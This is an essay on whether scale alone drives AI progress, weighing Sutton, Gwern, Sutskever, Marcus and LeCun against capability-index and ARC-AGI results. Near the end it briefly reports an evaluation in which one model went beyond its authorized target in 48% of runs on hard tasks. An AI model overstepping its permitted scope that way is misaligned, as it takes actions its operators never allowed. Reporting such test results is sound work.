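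Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, looked back over 70 years of AI research in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) and concluded that general methods that exploit computing work best in the end, "by a large margin". He argued that building researchers' knowledge of a subject into a program helps at first, but that simpler methods overtake such programs as computing gets cheaper. In chess the simpler method was deep search, which beat Kasparov in 1997. In Go, about 20 years later, it was search combined with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical models beat programs with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and neural networks later did better still.

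Sutton's argument hardly concerns network size. He names search and learning as the two methods that can use unlimited computing, and the chess program of 1997 had no large network. He claims that methods able to use more computing eventually beat those that can't, but he doesn't promise that either search or learning will produce intelligence.

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), written after OpenAI announced GPT-3, the writer Gwern Branwen argued for a "strong scaling hypothesis", the idea that once researchers have a design that works at any size, they can simply train larger networks and "ever more sophisticated behavior will emerge naturally". He contrasted this with a "weak" hypothesis that he attributed to DeepMind, in which researchers still have to invent the parts of a mind one by one, though each part improves as it grows.

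His main argument is about what a network must learn in order to predict text. The table gives his rough figures for the loss at each stage, in bits per character.

| What the network has learned | Loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| How common each letter is | about 5 |
| Spelling and punctuation | 3–4 |
| Which words occur together | under 3 |
| How to write sentences that make some sense | about 2 |
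| How to sound human for a few sentences | 1–2 |
| As much as a person | about 0.7 |

A network learning to predict text makes the easy gains first. Always choosing correctly between "he" and "she" saves less than 0.02 bits, and keeping track of which characters in a story are dead saves far less than that. Late in training, the network can improve only by learning things like whether ice cream melts in a freezer. Branwen argued that a network that predicted text as well as people do would have to understand what people understand.

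He admitted that this had long seemed like a magic trick to him. The network might need more text than exists, or might absorb facts without ever learning to reason. GPT-3 changed his mind because it could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to. But he could not predict what a further fall in loss would bring. He also seems to have confused two units when he wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss. Measured in the same unit, the loss fell by only about a quarter, from 2.3 to 1.73, so the new abilities came with a smaller improvement in prediction than he thought.

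"Scale is enough" can mean any of three things:

1. More parameters are enough.
2. More training of the same kind is enough, with larger networks learning to predict more text.
3. More computing of any kind is enough, including computing for reinforcement learning, for longer reasoning and for experiments that find better methods.

Branwen's strong scaling hypothesis is about more training of the same kind, because he wanted data and compute to grow with the network. Sutton's essay is closer to the claim about computing of any kind.

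In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutton whether language models are an example of the bitter lesson. Sutton said that they use massive computing and are in some ways a classic case. But they also take in a great deal of human knowledge, and he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Patel suggested that such systems could start from a language model. Sutton answered that starting from human knowledge had always turned out badly in practice. AlphaZero is evidence for Sutton's view, since it learned Go without human games and beat AlphaGo, which had started from them. The reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 are evidence for Patel's, because their developers started from human text and then applied reinforcement learning. Sutton also said that the bitter lesson was an observation about one period of history and might not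 hold for the next 70 years.

### More parameters

The Epoch Capabilities Index makes it possible to compare models of different sizes and dates. It puts the results of many benchmarks on one scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a similar index for mathematics, in which the probability of a correct answer is

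$$\sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the question's difficulty, $a$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A point on such an index has no meaning outside the scale, but it is useful for comparing gains.

In July 2024 Meta released three Llama 3.1 networks, all trained on about 15 trillion tokens. In Epoch AI's published table, the network with 8 billion parameters scores 115.4, the one with 70 billion 125.5 and the one with 405 billion 129.0. So each tenfold increase in size added about 8 points on average. The gain per tenfold increase was nearly 11 points between the two smaller networks and under 5 between the two larger ones, but the margins of error are wide enough that the slowdown may not be real. At 8 points per tenfold increase, a Llama network would need about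 170 trillion parameters to match GPT-5. At the slower rate, it would need about 16 quadrillion. Both figures are extrapolated much too far to be forecasts, but they suggest that relying on size would be very expensive.

Sara Hooker, who wrote about the hardware lottery, has also argued that the link between compute and performance is loose and keeps changing, because newer small networks often beat older large ones. Falcon-180B, released in September 2023 with 180 billion parameters, scored 111.7. Seven months later, Meta's Llama 3 scored 116.3 with 8 billion parameters and about a fifth as much training compute. This is evidence against relying on more training compute as well as more parameters.

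The results of 2026 have strengthened Hooker's point. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters, of which only 3 billion are active for each token, and it scores 145.0, 16 points more than the Llama network with 405 billion parameters. Among networks of the same generation, though, the larger one usually still scores higher. The Qwen 3.5 models from February 2026 score 144.0 with 35 billion parameters and 147.2 with 397 billion.

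### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was a large test of scaling up the same kind of training. According to the blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, OpenAI used ten times as much compute for its pretraining (the main training run) as for GPT-4's. OpenAI has not published the network's size, but *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, says the model cost 10 to 15 times as much per token as GPT-4o. No single OpenAI cluster had enough computing power for the training, so the company had to spread it across several.

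GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 on the index, 11 points more than GPT-4. The Llama networks gained about 8 points for the same increase in compute, so the extra pretraining worked at least as well as expected. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* reached the same conclusion by extrapolating from eight Llama 3 models. But two years of better data and methods also helped, and neither comparison separates their effect from that of compute.

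GPT-4.5 was still a disappointment. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, had scored 142.7 two months earlier. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

Each new GPT generation had used roughly a hundred times as much training compute as the last. To continue the pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP, which Colossus 2 could now perform in about 19 days at 40% of its peak speed. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. GPT-5 still scored 150, more than 12 points higher than GPT-4.5.

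Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI focused on post-training, the stages that follow the main pretraining run. Developers had typically used a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024 they learned to use reinforcement learning to train models to reason, which cut the pretraining compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of roughly ten. In Epoch's illustration, a developer spending $2 million on post-training could cut its pretraining spending from $200 million to $20 million and get the same performance. The factor of ten is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

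DeepSeek's models allow a cleaner comparison, because the company made its reasoning model R1 by further training DeepSeek-V3's base network. The number of parameters stayed the same, but the score rose from 133.1 to 139.7. On the Llama trend, a gain of that size would take about seven times as much pretraining compute, which is close to Epoch's figure. R1 also writes much longer answers, so part of the gain comes from inference compute.

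GPT-5 is therefore strong evidence that progress doesn't need ever larger networks. It is weak evidence that progress now takes less compute, because Epoch's estimate covers only the final training run. If experiments are included, developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5.

The savings may also be temporary. According to one estimate cited by Epoch AI, developers could increase the compute for this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months, and scaling it up further would take as much compute as scaling up pretraining.

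Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who left in 2024, thinks the period in which scaling drove progress is over. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever’s November 2025 interview* (2025), he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expected another age of research from 2026. He predicted that scaling models up another hundredfold would make a difference but would not transform what they can do. On the Llama trend, a hundredfold increase adds about 16 points, or a little over a year of progress at the recent pace, which fits his description quite well.

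Progress did not slow down in the months after the interview. The best score on the index rose from 153.1 in November 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026. This doesn't refute Sutskever, because he had predicted where progress would come from, not that it would stop.

### Reasoning models and the capability index

Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year. The best models without this kind of training had gained 6 points a year from March 2023 to February 2025. On its dashboard, Epoch AI sums up the causes of AI progress in the sentence "The story is dominated by scale." The index gives only partial support to this if scale means the size of training runs. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, including OpenAI's o3. On the Llama trend, a threefold increase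 is worth about 4 points, but o3 scored 21 points more than GPT-4. (The Llama networks grew without getting more data, so a developer who increased both would probably have gained somewhat more than 4.)

The other 17 points are hard to attribute because developers began to use more inference compute, more reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning within the same few months. Epoch AI doesn't try to estimate how much each contributed. Comparing pairs of closely related models helps a little.

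| Comparison | What changed | Index points gained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 to 405 billion parameters | Size and training compute | 13.6 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | Ten times the pretraining compute, plus data and methods | 11.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning and longer answers | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, Instruct to Thinking (July 2025) | Training to reason and longer answers | 5.7 |
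| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.5 Pro | Mostly inference compute | 3.0 |

Reasoning models may also get too much credit for the faster progress. The best non-reasoning models gained only 0.3 points between March 2023 and February 2024, then 11.1 points in the next twelve months. Their average of 6 points a year therefore combines a nearly flat year with one in which progress was almost as fast as it has been since. More than half of the second year's gain came by late September 2024, when the first reasoning models had only just appeared. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview. Something other than reasoning, perhaps better training data, had probably begun to speed up progress by then.

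The acceleration may also be limited to certain subjects. In the 2026 report, Epoch AI found acceleration in three of four measures, all concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. The fourth, WeirdML, gives a model five attempts to write working code for unusual machine learning problems without outside tools. Progress on it was steady and did not accelerate, but only about a year of data predates the first reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect.

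### The ARC puzzles

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, created the first ARC puzzles in 2019 because he thought high scores on familiar tasks were weak evidence of intelligence. With enough training data, a developer can make a program good at almost anything. He therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, and designed puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge.

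For years, making language models bigger hardly improved their scores on ARC puzzles. GPT-3 solved none in 2020, and GPT-4o solved about 5% in 2024. GPT-4.5, which had more pretraining, solved about 10%. In December 2024, two months before GPT-4.5's release, a test version of o3 solved 75.7%. With 172 times as much inference compute, it solved 87.5%, which cut its failures by about half. OpenAI had also trained o3 on public ARC puzzles, so practice may have contributed to the jump.

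*larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, an early essay on the forum LessWrong, had predicted that larger language models would remain weak at abstract reasoning compared with their other abilities. On these puzzles, the prediction held up well for models that answer immediately, but it failed once developers trained models to reason.

The third set, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it, and the score depends on how many actions this takes compared with the number people take. The table shows the results from 2026. The standard software is the same for every company, while the provider's software manages the model's memory as its developer intended.

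| Model | Software | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | Official test | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Official test | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Standard | Official test | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Official test | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider's | Official test | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Public games | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Provider's | Public games | 38.3% |

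OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why the software matters so much. The standard software threw away the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped its oldest parts. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarize long histories instead. The score nearly tripled, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

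The two headline scores for GPT-6 Astra use different amounts of reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results at each reasoning setting, with maximum-setting scores of 62.7% using the standard software and 98.6% using OpenAI's. With the standard software, the model scored only 17.5% when it used a little reasoning, its lowest result, and 35.2% with reasoning turned off. With OpenAI's software, which let the model keep what it had already worked out, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered, and every setting scored at least 96.7%.

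A larger network or more computing can't explain this improvement, because the network was the same and the better result at the maximum setting cost less, about $17,000 instead of $26,000. But memory management doesn't explain Astra's whole score. Similar software took GPT-5.6 Sol to only 38.3%, so Astra is probably also a much better model, although the public games and the official test are not directly comparable. The scores don't show whether Astra improved because of its size, its training data or its training method.

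Strands Agents, a company that sells agent software, reports in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* that its software raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. If an independent test confirms this, much of the apparent difference between the leading models on ARC-AGI-3 comes from the software around them.

Chollet's benchmark has therefore lost much of its force as an argument against present methods. Astra, using OpenAI's software, needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize, which runs the test, had expected people to stay ahead on this measure. It now calls Astra's results a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is as generally intelligent as a person, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, which the real world often lacks.

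### Computing that finds better methods

The most defensible version of "scale is enough" is that more computing leads researchers to the methods they lack. Companies act as if they believe this. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments, not final training runs or serving users. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development that year, while a model like GPT-4.5 cost at most a few hundred million dollars to train. Moravec wanted fast machines partly to help researchers find the methods they lacked.

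The history of the transformer only partly supports this claim. In 2017 a team at Google trained the larger of its first two transformers in three and a half days on eight graphics chips. Many other laboratories could have afforded that but didn't have the idea. In 2004, however, very few people could have run the same experiment, because eight of those chips were about as fast as that year's leading supercomputer.

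The claim that enough computing will find every method intelligence needs is almost impossible to disprove. McCarthy said that AI needed breakthroughs as well as speed. If people with large computers make the breakthroughs, a believer in scale can credit the computers, and if no breakthroughs come, the believer can ask for larger ones. The claim would be testable if its supporters predicted how much progress a given amount of experimental computing should produce. Without such a prediction it is a guess, although the weaker claim that more computing helps people find methods is well supported.

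### Symbols and the physical world

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that scaling laws are only observations and might stop holding. In his view, neural networks would stay unreliable until researchers combined them with the explicit rules of symbolic AI.

Deep learning has progressed far too fast since 2022 to fit the title of Gary Marcus's essay from that year, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". His argument for explicit symbols has held up better. In ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra wrote its notes in a compact code it made up for each game, with exact coordinates and ordered lists of moves. When researchers let it run programs, it wrote its own search algorithms and tools for reading the board. So explicit symbols seem useful for this kind of problem, but the network produced them itself, whereas Marcus expected researchers to have to build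 them in.

Yann LeCun, whose 1989 digit reader was an early success for neural networks, believes that text is the wrong place to start. Language models learn what people write about the world, but he thinks intelligence requires a model of the world itself, learned largely from video and other sensory data. In 2022 he gave the example of an object on a table. Everyone knows that the object moves when somebody pushes the table, but he doubted that any text explained this and predicted that no future GPT would learn it. Language models were soon able to say correctly what happens to the object.

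Sutton makes the related objection that a language model predicts what a person would say instead of what will happen. ARC-AGI-3 is evidence against the strong form of this objection. To play well, Astra had to predict the results of its own actions in games it had never seen. But these games are small, fully predictable worlds, and good results in them don't establish that a model trained mainly on text can learn to predict what will happen in a kitchen or on a street.

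### What is still in dispute

New results have split the dispute about learning from few examples into two, one about learning a new task after training and one about the training itself. Within a single game, Astra learns from fewer actions than most people. But its developers first had to train it, and training a language model takes an enormous amount of text. Children hear or read fewer than about 100 million words by the age of 13, while Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, about 150,000 times as many. Defenders of scale reply that evolution gave children a head start and that children also learn from sight and touch. Both are true, but neither explains how to train a network with as little text as a child needs.

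Sutton's main concern is learning after deployment. An employee becomes useful by learning about particular clients and colleagues, and Sutton argues that the world is too large for anybody to put all of this into a model beforehand. The parameters of today's language models normally stay fixed once training ends. Changing them is risky, because training a network on something new can erase what it learned earlier. Developers instead let a model keep notes and summaries, and the ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that this works much better than many people expected. The games in that test are short compared with a job, though, and nobody knows whether notes can replace years of experience.

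LeCun also has an argument about reliability. If a model makes an unrecoverable mistake with probability $e$ at each token, the chance that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is

$$(1-e)^n$$

With one such mistake in every 1,000 tokens, an answer of 5,000 tokens would be correct less than 1% of the time. Reasoning models have weakened this argument because they often detect a mistake and start again, so most mistakes are recoverable. Whether they detect enough of them depends on the task. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports a test of whether a model stays within its permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but the test is OpenAI's own, designed after a particular incident.

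The results from 2025 and 2026 provide the least evidence about physical skill, because the scores above come from games, exams and programming problems that all take place on a computer. When Patel remarked that AI systems can do difficult mathematics but lack the continual learning that all mammals have, Sutton replied "Moravec's paradox", referring to Moravec's old observation that it is easier to make computers do well on intelligence tests than to make them see and move like a one-year-old. More text is unlikely to fix this, and robots have no equivalent of the internet to learn from. LeCun points out that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry two megabytes a second, the child has taken in about 10^14 bytes, which he compares with all the text used to train a large language model.

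The supply of text is also limited. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people, though the true figure could be a third of that or three times as much. By the 20-token rule, a month of training on Colossus 2 at peak speed would use 114 trillion tokens. If training compute then kept growing fivefold a year, the largest runs would need all 300 trillion within about 14 months. Developers can train a network on the same text several times, but it learns less from each pass.

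Sutskever has compared this text to fossil fuel, because people will not produce another internet. Patel accepts the comparison but argues, in a later episode summarized in StationLM's *Dwarkesh Podcast*, that fossil fuels did not put civilization on a "dead end track", even though they will run out. Human text may similarly have been what developers needed to build models good enough to learn from their own attempts. Reinforcement learning can produce unlimited new training data wherever a program can check the answers, so the shortage is less serious for mathematics and programming than for work that only people can judge. But somebody has to build the problems and simulated environments in which models practice, and Epoch AI lists these among the things that could hold back further scaling.
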